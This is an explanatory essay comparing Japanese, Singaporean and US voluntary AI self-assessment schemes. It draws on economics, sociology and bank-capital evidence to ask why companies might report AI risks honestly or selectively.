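# Self-assessment regimes in AI governance and their record of honest reporting

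## What Japan, Singapore and the White House ask companies to assess

Self-assessment, in AI governance, means that a company judges the risks of its own AI system or the quality of its own safety practices. Governments use it when they want companies to look for dangers but have no inspectorate to do so, or do not want one. Between 2019 and 2024, Japan, Singapore and the United States under President Biden each set up such a scheme. Participating companies may fill in a checklist, run tests on their own computers or publish a report on a new model. They nearly always know more about the system than the people who read the results, so the scheme's value depends heavily on honest reporting.

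A voluntary commitment is a public promise a company makes to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Verification is a check of a company's report by someone the company does not control, using evidence other than the report. For example, a restaurant that fills in its own hygiene form has assessed itself, and an official who wants to verify the form has to look in the fridge as well as read the answers.

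A report can fail in four ways that are easily confused. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice in three out of a hundred trials. If the developer publishes nothing about medical advice, that is non-disclosure, and an outsider cannot tell whether it ran the test. If it publishes good results on coding and offensive language but leaves out the medical trials, that is selective reporting, which can mislead the reader even though every sentence may be true. If it says its tests found no dangerous advice, that is misreporting, because the statement is false. Silent revision occurs if the developer once promised in a published rule to run medical trials before every release, later cut the rule, and left the cut out of its own account of what had changed.

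Each failure takes different evidence to detect. Anyone who reads the published documents can find non-disclosure, though it proves little, since a company that discloses nothing may have done excellent work. To show selective reporting, someone has to know about results the company kept back. Showing misreporting requires a fact from outside the report to check it against, and showing silent revision requires comparing the old text, the new text and the company's list of changes. The design of a scheme largely determines which of this evidence an outsider could ever find.

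### Japan's guidelines and checklist

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications run the country's scheme. In April 2024 they merged three older sets of guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business, which they review every year. Version 1.1 followed in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to Kitahama's *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The current text, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), is non-binding soft law that describes what companies should do.

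The ministries sort companies by role. A developer, such as a firm that trains a language model, builds AI models and systems and may go on adjusting them after release. A provider, such as a firm that builds the model into a travel-booking app, puts an AI system into a product or service and supplies it to others. A business user, such as a hotel chain that runs the app, uses that product in its own work. One company can hold several roles. Yuka Minoda notes in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026) that under version 1.2, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and supplies the resulting system is both a developer and a provider. People who use AI outside business have no duties under the guidelines, though companies should protect them.

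Ten principles apply across the roles. Each company should apply seven of them itself: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. It should pursue the other three, education, fair competition and innovation, together with the rest of society. Accountability comes closest to a reporting duty. The two ministries want a company to explain regularly to its stakeholders how it follows the principles, including the known risks of its systems, its countermeasures, and any risk that prevents it from putting a principle into practice. Stakeholders include anyone whom the use of AI might affect, even indirectly. However, companies need to explain only to a reasonable extent and may protect trade secrets, and the ministries set no form, date or place of publication.

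Appendix 7 turns the principles into a form that companies can fill in. Part A of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *チェックリスト* ("Checklist", 2026) has nine questions for businesses of every kind. They cover human rights, safety, bias, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, whether the company has written policies, and whether it is considering concrete ways to carry all this out. Some of the questions are broad. The one on bias covers whether the company tries to remove hidden bias, recognises that some will remain, and has judged the remainder to be tolerable. Because the question has only one box, a company that works hard to remove bias but has never judged the remainder cannot record those two facts separately.

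Part B holds twelve further items for advanced AI, among them publishing a system's capabilities and limits and working towards the sharing of incident reports. They come from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's presidency in 2023. (A separate G7 reporting framework grew out of the same process, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes companies' answers to it.)

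In the ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026), a company reads the guidelines, uses a checklist to confirm what it ought to be doing, and then plans specific measures on a worksheet. Before it starts, it decides who will be responsible and enters a date for the next review. The ministries expect companies to rewrite both forms. A company may drop worksheet items it does not need and draw up its own checklist to suit its business. That is sensible when the same document has to serve both a bakery with a chatbot and a laboratory that trains models. However, two completed checklists need not contain the same questions, so nobody could use them to rank companies.

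The procedure in the outline has no step at which a company sends its completed checklist to a ministry, publishes it or shows it to an auditor, so nobody collects the checklists. Appendix 2 lists "Considering proactive disclosure of AI governance practices" among its management goals, but a company can meet that goal without disclosing anything. A completed checklist therefore reaches the company's managers and staff, plus any customers or suppliers the company chooses to show. The company breaks no rule by keeping the checklist private, and if it does, a false tick misleads mainly the company itself.

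The AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, now gives the guidelines a statutory basis. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), Article 7 obliges businesses that develop, provide or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines on proper conduct, which it did in December 2025. Article 16 is the important provision for honest reporting. It requires the government to analyse cases in which people infringe citizens' rights by using AI for wrongful purposes or by improper methods, and to give businesses guidance and advice based on what it learns.

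The Act has no penalty clause and does not require companies to submit a self-assessment. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, adds that the government may publicly name businesses that violate their obligations. The English text of Article 16 does not expressly allow this, so the basis would have to be its closing words on providing information and taking "other necessary measures". The government therefore has a legal basis for investigating a company after something has gone wrong, and the likely sanction is embarrassment. It has no routine way of learning before then that a checklist was false.

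Companies may face more pressure from ordinary civil law. Lawyers at Kitahama see the guidelines becoming a de facto standard, and warn that a company could be liable in contract, negligence or product liability if it neglects its risk analysis and an AI agent (a system that acts on its own to reach a goal) then causes an accident. The same applies to a company that recognised a serious risk but still left human judgement out of the design. A worksheet could then be used as evidence that the company took care, or that it knew of the risk and did nothing. How courts would treat such evidence is still uncertain, since Kitahama says there are very few precedents.

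### Singapore's frameworks and AI Verify

Singapore started earlier and has specified in more detail what should count as evidence. Its Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published the Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, describes the framework as voluntary guidance for private companies that deploy AI. Its two main principles are that decisions involving AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put human safety and well-being first.

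The Framework then covers four areas of practice: a company's internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. To decide how much human involvement is needed, the company considers how probable and how severe a harm would be. A music service can let its software choose the next song without human review, while a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications has more reason to have a person decide whether to refuse one.

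The second edition of the Framework came with the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), a checklist that companies use to compare their own governance against the Framework. Like the Japanese checklist, it produces a company's opinion of its own procedures, and a reader who distrusts the company has little evidence to check that opinion against.

The government saw the weakness. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about the May 2022 launch of the next scheme, says voluntary self-assessment "is a start" but argues that companies now need to back their claims in a way others can verify. The new scheme, AI Verify, was a joint project of the PDPC and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body for the digital economy. It consists of a testing framework and a software toolkit.

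The framework covers eleven principles:

- transparency, explainability and reproducibility
- safety, security and robustness
- fairness and data governance
- accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being

For each principle, the AI Verify framework lists the outcomes a company should achieve, the processes that lead to them, and the evidence that would document each process. In a process check, the company states whether it followed a given procedure (yes, no or not applicable) and what supports its answer. The counts on the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page add up to 106 checks, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency and one for explainability.

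Check 4.3.1 in the *AI Verify Testing Framework* document, under safety, is typical of the more demanding ones. Its first instruction is to "Document the intended use cases, capabilities, impact and limitations of AI models". The company should also involve the relevant people in identifying risks, gather feedback through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and independent evaluation, and record which failures it wants to prevent and whether its safeguards are adequate. The evidence is "Documentary evidence of risk assessment done for specific use cases", which should include a "plan to halt development or deployment if it poses unacceptable risk". The three boxes and a space for elaboration appear beside the check.

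That is much more specific than anything in the Japanese checklist, and an auditor could check whether the company has a halting plan. But a "Yes" records only that the company has done the assessment and holds the documents. A company can truthfully tick "Yes" whether a careful study found a grave danger or a two-page study found nothing. Ticking "Yes" without the documents would be misreporting in the strict sense, but the more likely problem is that a customer will read a truthful "Yes" as a finding that the system is safe.

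Technical tests are meant to provide evidence that documents cannot. For traditional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, the toolkit includes open-source software that measures which inputs drove a result, how well the model handles unexpected input, and whether it treats groups differently. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the company runs benchmarks and red-teaming under check 4.1.1, with tools such as Project Moonshot. The company runs all these tests on its own premises, which keeps its data and model private but also means that outsiders see only the output it shares.

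Singapore's AI Verify sets no pass mark. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the pilot version had no thresholds because AI and methods for testing it were changing too fast, and that IMDA planned to gather experience first and add thresholds later. In the current text of check 4.1.1, people such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team still decide whether the scores are acceptable for the use in question. The repeatability check likewise measures outputs against limits that the system's owner accepts. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* states that businesses set their own benchmarks and that a tested system may still carry risks or biases.

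The name AI Verify can therefore mislead. The scheme gives a company the means to demonstrate its own claims, which is self-assessment in the sense used here until an outside party gets involved. The AI Verify Foundation does list external auditors among the intended users, and the 2022 post anticipated independent testing firms and bodies that would certify their reports. Under check 3.12.1, a company that relies on another firm's model should build its own test cases and use them to check the seller's accuracy claim. A buyer who does this has carried out verification in the full sense, but buyers are not required to do it.

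Several checks concern publication. One is whether the company reports accuracy, limitations, risk assessments and red-teaming results to users and relevant authorities, "where applicable". Another is whether, where the public interest warrants it, the company releases a system card, a document that describes a system's tests, limits and risks. A company may answer "No" to either without penalty.

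Singapore's IMDA opened the AI Verify code to everyone in June 2023. In May 2024 it published a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI with the AI Verify Foundation, which it had set up to develop the tools. The testing framework has included checks for generative AI since 29 May 2025, and in January 2026 IMDA issued a further framework, for AI agents. All of these are voluntary, and companies still keep the results they produce with the government's questions and software.

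### The White House commitments

The American scheme has no form to fill in. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a common set of promises to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed up on 12 September, and Apple followed on 26 July 2024, which brought the number to sixteen. The companies promised to:

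1. test models through red-teaming by their own staff and by outside experts, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and bias;
2. share information with governments and with one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance with bounties;
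5. develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks;
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as disease and climate change.

Under the public reporting commitment, a company promises to publish certain information about each significant new release in scope. This includes the safety evaluations it ran, the limitations that affect proper use, the model's effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The company may withhold details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. Developers now usually put this material in a system card. Many have also published safety frameworks, which set rules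 for testing their most capable models and acting on the results. These frameworks were not part of the 2023 text.

Where a promise in the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than the "current" industry frontier, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 given as markers. This excluded every model already on the market. Whether later models are covered depends on what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, all of today's leading models are covered. If the frontier moves up with each release, a company slightly behind the leader might not have to report at all.

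The White House assigned no one to monitor the companies. It named no office to collect their reports, set no deadlines, prescribed no format and arranged no access for inspectors. Officials could read a system card only when the public could. Some of the promises would be hard to monitor anyway. For example, it is hard to say how little research a company must do before it has broken its promise to prioritize research. Outside researchers later scored the companies on what they had published, but the White House had neither requested nor funded that work.

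A false public statement can still have legal consequences in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, may act against deceptive business practices, which could include an untrue claim in a system card. That power covers statements a company chooses to make, so it does little when a company never publishes a report.

### Why the governments kept it voluntary

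Japan's ministries give three reasons in the preface to the guidelines: legislation changes more slowly than the technology, detailed rules might hold back innovation, and the country looks to AI to help with a shrinking workforce. The ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) lists support for companies' voluntary efforts as one of three basic concepts. According to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, the ambition behind the 2025 statute is for Japan to become the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

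The ministries think companies have a reason to behave well without compulsion. They warn that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inappropriate or insufficient. This only works if society can see those efforts. Companies keep the checklist internal, so society would have to rely mostly on the explanations that companies owe their stakeholders.

Singapore's approach has more to do with its size. The Future of Privacy Forum gives two reasons for the light regulation: the government counts on AI for economic growth and fears that heavy regulation would drive away investment, and a small country expects to follow the world's AI rules more than to set them. Singapore therefore chose to "take the world where it is" and map AI Verify onto the frameworks of larger jurisdictions. Self-testing also appeals to companies, which might refuse to give a government laboratory their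 models or customer data. IMDA needed willing participants because it hoped to gather benchmarks from them and contribute these to international standards.

Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration presented the companies' commitments as a temporary measure until the government acted. Under their terms, the commitments last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force. The government took a partial step in October 2023, when an executive order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

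The speed of the technology is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is a weaker argument against checking, because a government can let a company choose its tests and still require it to file the results, or send someone to repeat a few of them. Cost and the fear of losing investment are more direct arguments against outside checks, which take money, time and access to things companies keep confidential.

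### One chatbot under the three schemes

A hypothetical example shows how the schemes treat the same bad test result. A company called Tern trains a new language model and uses it to build a customer-service chatbot for sale to online shops. In Tern's own tests with angry customers demanding refunds, the chatbot promises a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow in 4 out of 100 conversations. Tern decides to launch the chatbot.

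In Japan, Tern is both developer and provider, the shops are business users, and the shoppers are non-business users. Tern's staff tick all nine questions on the checklist, with some justification, because they test for safety, have a privacy policy and give every shop a manual. The checklist has no space for the figure of 4%. The worksheet might include an entry such as "false refund promises: a person approves refunds above 10,000 yen; product manager responsible; review in June". Tern's managers read the worksheet, while the shops read the manual, which should warn them of foreseeable risks if Tern follows the guidelines. A shop could contradict Tern once complaints come in, as could an employee who has seen the tests. The government might look into the matter under Article 16 if customers suffer real harm.

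In Singapore, Tern uses ISAGO to consider how much human involvement refunds need, and decides that a person should be able to step in. For AI Verify's check 4.3.1, it prepares a file that includes the 4% figure among the known limitations and a plan for switching the bot off. For check 4.1.1, it runs standard benchmarks and its own refund test, and the product manager and the risk team agree that 4% is acceptable. With both checks complete, Tern can send its customers a summary report. If the report lists the completed checks but leaves out the refund result, it is accurate but selective, and the shops still do not know about the refunds.

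A careful shop can still check Tern's number by following check 3.12.1, putting 500 of its own refund conversations to the bot and counting the false promises. If it finds 60, or 12%, it has a figure that Tern does not control. The gap alone would not prove dishonesty, since the shop's customers may be angrier or its refund policy more complicated than those in Tern's test, but Tern would need to explain it.

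The White House commitments apply to Tern only if it has signed them and its model is in scope. If so, Tern has committed to publishing a report when it releases the model. The report should cover the refund problem if it is a significant limitation that affects proper use, but Tern decides whether it is. Tern could report at length on tests for biological weapons and hacking, which the commitments single out, and omit refunds because the fault is in the chatbot product rather than the model. This report would have the largest readership of the three, including customers, journalists, academics and competitors. Any of them with access to the model may test it and publish a different number, and the outside experts Tern hired for red-teaming may speak up if their contracts allow it, but no official is assigned to challenge the report.

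Finally, suppose Tern told its customers that it would repeat the refund test before every update, then dropped the practice a year later. Tern can delete the promise without any outsider knowing if it was recorded only on the worksheet. If it was in a public document, someone with an old copy can find the change even if Tern doesn't announce it.

The table compares the schemes. The last column covers what the schemes provide and the general law that might apply.

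| Scheme | Who assesses | What is published | Who checks | What follows from a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business, Appendix 7 | The company, with a checklist and worksheet it may rewrite | Nothing by requirement; the company should explain its conduct to stakeholders to a reasonable extent | Nobody as a matter of routine; the government may study cases of harm under the 2025 Act | No penalty; government guidance and possibly public naming; possible civil liability after an accident |
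| Singapore: ISAGO | The company, against the Model AI Governance Framework | Nothing by requirement | Nobody, unless the company invites someone | No penalty in the scheme |
| Singapore: AI Verify | The company, with process checks and technical tests on its own premises | Whatever the company chooses to share, such as a summary report | An external auditor if the company hires one; a buyer who runs its own tests | No penalty and no pass mark to lose; contract or consumer law if the company used the answer to sell |
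| United States: White House commitments of 2023 | The company, with outside red-teamers of its choice | A report for each significant new model in scope | No government monitor; researchers, journalists and users if they wish | No penalty for breaking the promise; the Federal Trade Commission may act against a deceptive public statement |

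## Why a company would report a risk, or keep it quiet

None of the three schemes punishes a company for keeping a bad test result to itself, so whether Tern tells its customers about the false refund promises depends mostly on what it expects to gain or lose. Economists studied this kind of choice long before chatbots, mainly with polluters and lawbreakers in mind. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled when a person who has caused harm would report it to the authorities, and later writers extended the model to companies.

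### The cost of reporting and the cost of getting caught

In the model, someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a penalty, r, for certain. Someone who says nothing faces an inspection with probability p. The inspector always discovers the truth, and the penalty is then s. A person who cares only about the average cost reports if

r ≤ p × s.

If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of an inspection is one in ten, staying silent costs $100,000 on average, so a person reports if reporting costs $100,000 or less. People who dislike risk would pay somewhat more for certainty.

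For a company, the terms cover more than fines. In *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, Stafford (2005) applied similar reasoning to an American policy that lowers fines for companies that disclose their own environmental violations. The analysis counted the cost of fixing a violation as part of the cost of disclosing it. For an AI developer, the cost of reporting, r, would include extra testing, a later launch and any customers lost because of the news. The chance of detection, p, is how likely a regulator, journalist, customer or employee is to expose the problem if the company keeps quiet. The cost of being caught, s, includes lawsuits and lost sales as well as the fine.

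Suppose a developer finds, shortly before launch, that its model gives real help to hackers. Reporting this would delay the launch and cost $20 million. If the developer keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being caught, and the law caps the fine at $1 million. The expected fine is therefore at most $100,000, so reporting costs at least 200 times as much as keeping quiet. The table shows which changes would alter the decision and which would not.

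| What changes | Cost of reporting (r) | Chance of detection (p) | Cost if caught (s) | Average cost of silence (p × s) | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20m | 10% | $1m | $0.1m | No |
| Detection becomes certain | $20m | 100% | $1m | $1m | No |
| A company that is caught must also delay | $20m | 10% | $21m | $2.1m | No |
| The fine rises to $200m | $20m | 10% | $200m | $20m | Yes, just |
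| Detection rises to 50% and the fine to $40m | $20m | 50% | $40m | $20m | Yes, just |
| Exposure also costs $250m in lost sales | $20m | 10% | $251m | $25.1m | Yes |
| A report no longer delays the launch and takes $50,000 of staff time | $0.05m | 10% | $1m | $0.1m | Yes |

Better detection alone isn't enough to make a company report a risk when the fine is capped at $1 million, which is also the ceiling in California's law for the largest AI developers. Even a company certain to be caught would rather pay the fine than the cost of the delay.

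Kaplow and Shavell would lower r. If the authority charges people who report exactly p × s, they have no reason to hide what they did, the harmful act is no more attractive than before, and the authority saves the cost of investigating them. This is harder to arrange for AI, because a regulator can waive a fine but can't give a company back the time it loses to a delayed launch. If the regulator instead lets the company launch on time in return for a report, the public learns about the risk but loses the protection that a delay might have given.

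The discount also works only if everyone who doesn't take it faces a real threat. In the version of the model with several kinds of harm, the authority's best strategy is to inspect people who claim to have done nothing wrong more often than anyone else. The AI schemes have no inspectors, so p is almost entirely the chance that journalists, customers or staff will find out.

A low p × s can also discourage a company from looking for problems. In Stafford's version, a company must pay for an internal audit to learn of an accidental violation, and it has no reason to do so if it would not disclose what it found. AI developers have other reasons to test, since faults annoy customers. But those reasons are weaker for a fault that harms strangers, such as a model helping with a cyberattack, than for a chatbot that gives away its clients' money.

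### Why silence ought to look bad

Another line of theory suggests that companies will disclose even without the threat of a fine. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may stay silent or vague, but may not lie. If the label says "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the label is blank, the buyer concludes that the box is empty, so the seller can do no better than print the true number.

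The same reasoning works for several companies. Suppose four developers have chatbots that fail in 1, 3, 5 and 7 out of 100 conversations. If all four keep quiet, buyers assume the average of 4, so the two best developers gain by publishing their figures. Buyers then know that the remaining two average 6, so the developer with 5 publishes as well, and everyone can work out that the last one is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer treats anything withheld as very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by telling everything.

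In Grossman's model, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. If AI risk reports worked like apple labels, a government could punish false statements and leave disclosure voluntary, which is roughly what the United States did. Whether the reports work that way depends on four conditions.

Readers must be able to check a report. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Tern's refund figure is fairly easy to check, like the diamond's weight, because a shop can run the test again. Reports on some of the gravest risks are the hardest to check. A statement that a model gives little help with biological weapons, for example, is closer to the doctor's claim, because it rests on expert judgement and on tests that the developer may have good reason not to publish.

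A company must also expect disclosure to do it little harm. Publishing a number is easy, but the reaction to it can badly hurt the company. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn the public about a dangerous capability. The warning helps people defend themselves, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research.

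In an invented example, a warning is worth $10 million to a laboratory, mostly because better defences reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Competitors speed up after half of all warnings, which costs a laboratory $12 million if it has a valuable lead and $4 million if it does not. A warning therefore costs the leader $6 million on average and the other laboratory $2 million. That leaves the leader willing to spend up to $4 million on preparing the evidence and the other laboratory up to $8 million, so the laboratory with the most advanced system is more likely to stay silent. However, Ding finds that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they provoke competitors.

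A safety risk that a company reports can also be evidence that its model is capable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Whatever Anthropic's motive, the same result may alarm regulators and impress investors, so readers can't always tell which results a company would want to hide.

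A company's incentive to report a risk also depends on how sceptical readers are of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' guesses about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they had good reason to keep quiet. People who read AI risk reports get little such feedback, because withheld test results seldom come to light.

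Milgrom also considers a very sceptical buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, say 10 test results out of 40. The salesman then reports the 10 most favourable. The buyer assumes the other 30 are no better than the worst of those 10, but never learns how bad they are. A long system card may well work like this, since few readers get beyond the summary.

Finally, readers have to know that the company has the information. The apple buyer is sure that the seller has counted the apples, but a silent developer may never have run the test. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have dangerous models, half of each group run a test, and the 25 with good results publish them. Of the 75 silent developers, 25 got a bad result and 50 never ran the test, and half of those 50 also have dangerous models. Silence should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a developer's model is dangerous from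 50% to 67%, which is well short of certainty, because readers can't tell a developer with a bad result from one that never ran the test.

Singapore's process checks could help with this. A customer who sees a "Yes" to check 4.3.1 knows that a risk assessment exists, and has reason to suspect the worst if the company refuses to show it. However, the customer has to see the answer and know to ask for the assessment. Unravelling plausibly describes what happens when an expert buyer asks about an ordinary product fault, but it fits the general public and catastrophic risks rather badly.

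### Bad reports without bad intentions

In the economic models, a company knows its risks and decides what to say. Sociologists have described how an organisation can give a misleading account of itself even when nobody in it intends to deceive.

One explanation, from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), is that organisations adopt committees, policies and procedures partly because society expects respectable organisations to have them. The paper describes such rules as myths that bring an organisation legitimacy and resources and help it survive. The rules may fit the daily work poorly, so the organisation decouples the two, displaying its formal structure while the work goes on separately.

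At Tern, decoupling might begin when a responsible-AI team completes the Japanese worksheet in April. The engineers, who are working to a sales deadline, replace the model in June and never open the worksheet. In July the team tells a customer that Tern has assessed its chatbot. If the customer takes that to mean the current version, Tern has misreported, even though the team was sincere.

The other explanation is that an organisation's own structure can hide information, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision calls structural secrecy. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had at first thought the accident looked like the work of "amoral, calculating managers" at NASA. Psych Safety, a site about psychological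 safety at work, explains that the division of labour and the barriers between work groups prevented anyone from putting all the information together. Facts that look damning afterwards were spread across the organisation, and each seemed reasonable to the people who held it.

Vaughan also described a gradual change in what people at NASA regarded as normal. PSNet (2005), an American government site on patient safety, summarises this as a culture in which staff played down or explained away unwelcome test results. Something similar could happen at Tern without anyone acting in bad faith. A tester records false promises in 4% of conversations, a weekly summary mentions "some refund issues", and the person who writes the customer manual sees only that the model passed. After a launch without incident, staff come to regard 4% as normal and 6% in the next version as close enough.

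Larger fines do little to get a risk reported if no one in the company has pieced together the evidence for it, though they may persuade managers to pay someone to do so. An outside test can find the risk whether or not anyone has lied.

### Choosing a flattering test

A company can also understate a risk by choosing a favorable method, which falls somewhere between lying and making an honest mistake. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, studied this choice in banks. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its own capital, and to use more capital when the loans are riskier. Many banks are allowed to estimate the risk with their own models. A bank that has several plausible models can pick the one with the lowest estimate and lend more against the same capital. Colliard mentions Goldman Sachs, which in August 2007 suffered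 several losses in a row that, according to its models, should occur once in 10¹³⁵ years.

An AI developer has just as much room for choice. It decides which version of a model to test, how hard to try to break the safeguards and what score counts as safe. If one red team finds nothing in two days and another finds five serious flaws in two months, a developer that has both results but reports only the first is reporting selectively, even though its report contains no false statements. If the developer ordered only the two-day test because it expected a favorable result, it has no bad result to hide.

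One remedy for banks is to penalise those that reported low risk and then suffered unusually large losses. This works reasonably well when losses are frequent enough to compare with the forecasts. Colliard points out that it fails for very rare, very large losses, because by the time one shows that the bank's risk model was wrong, the bank has collapsed and can't pay. A penalty for AI developers would have the same weakness. Tern's refund figure would prove wrong within weeks, but a developer that had underestimated the chance of a catastrophe might look honest until one happened and left it unable to pay a fine.

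Colliard also suggests a way to tell strategy from honest error. If banks choose models strategically, their estimates should become more optimistic when demand for loans rises and optimism is more profitable. Honest mistakes should not depend on what is profitable. The test is useful but imperfect for AI, because commercial pressure could gradually lower a team's standards without anyone choosing a convenient method. Vaughan's account includes pressures of this kind, from schedules and competition for funds.

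### What can make honesty pay

The worked example leaves out several things that could favour honesty, the most familiar of which is reputation. Klein and Leffler (1981) note in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that economists have long thought brand names and reputations encourage firms to keep their promises when no outsider enforces them. A developer that expects years of sales to hospitals and banks has more to lose from a scandal than from a $1 million fine. In the table, $250 million in lost sales was enough to reverse the decision at a 10% chance of detection. It would not have been enough at 5%, because reputation raises the cost of being caught, and its effect therefore depends on the chance of detection.

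Customers can also give a company a reason to report risks. If a bank refuses to buy a model without seeing the bad results as well as the good ones, a full report wins a sale, and the company may gain more than it loses by reporting. This works best for large customers who know what to ask for. A small shop that buys Tern's chatbot probably has neither the staff to read a test report nor the bargaining power to demand one.

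Employees also give a company reason to report a risk. Some join AI companies because they worry about the risks, and they may refuse to sign a misleading report, resign over it or talk to a journalist. A company that conceals a risk may therefore lose staff and is more likely to be found out. Employees offer less protection against structural secrecy, because they can't object to something they don't know about.

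Companies may also report honestly because they hope to avoid stricter rules. One scandal could lead to a binding law for the whole industry, so every developer has an interest in the others' honesty. This motive is probably weaker than it sounds, because a company keeps all the profit from its own concealment but shares the cost of a new law with its competitors. A regulator's goodwill is a more direct reward. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, found that American environmental regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that disclosed their own violations. The three AI schemes can hardly offer that reward, because the governments involved don't carry out inspections that they could reduce.

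### Four predictions

These arguments imply a pattern that can be tested against evidence. They don't establish how honest AI companies are, because nobody knows the true values of r, p and s for any of them.

1. Omissions should outnumber falsehoods. A false statement can lead to a lawsuit or a deception case, while silence usually breaks no rule. The comparison will be hard to make, since omissions are also harder to prove.
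2. Companies should disclose favourable facts more often than unfavourable ones. If unravelling worked, bad results would appear about as reliably as good ones. Findings of dangerous ability may be an exception, because they can also serve as advertising.
3. Underreporting should grow with the gain from it. A company with a costly launch at stake should report less than one with little to lose. If errors are just as common when nothing is at stake, honest mistakes become the better explanation.
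4. Honesty should rise with the chance of detection. Companies should report more accurately where someone is likely to check, provided that being caught costs them enough to matter. The effect should be weaker where the people who write the report don't know about the problem, unless the prospect of a check makes them go and look.

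## What banks' and polluters' reports looked like when checked

To test these predictions, a researcher needs an independent record of the facts a company reports. AI has few such records. Banking has good ones because borrowers either repay their loans or default, and pollution control has some because governments inspect factories and measure the air around them. In both fields, companies reported to regulators with far more power than anyone who reads an AI company's system card.

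### How a bank sets its own safety margin

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which absorbs losses. Under the 1988 international rules, known as Basel I, a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to a company, whether the company was a giant utility or a struggling start-up.

The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, gave banks the option of estimating each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower would fail to pay within the next year. A bank that did so put the estimate into a formula written by the regulators to calculate how much capital it needed. It needed €5.19 of capital per €100 lent if its estimate was 0.38%, the median in Germany, and €6.09 if its estimate was 0.54%.

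Supervisors examined every bank model in advance, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. It also had to check the model against actual defaults every year. None of the three AI schemes supervises a company's tests this closely.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's loan register to check the accuracy of banks' estimates. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study, generally the largest, chose the model-based option. These banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved each model, a process that could take five years. They also reported default probabilities for the portfolios still awaiting approval. Those estimates had no effect on the banks' capital requirements, so the waiting portfolios served as a comparison group.

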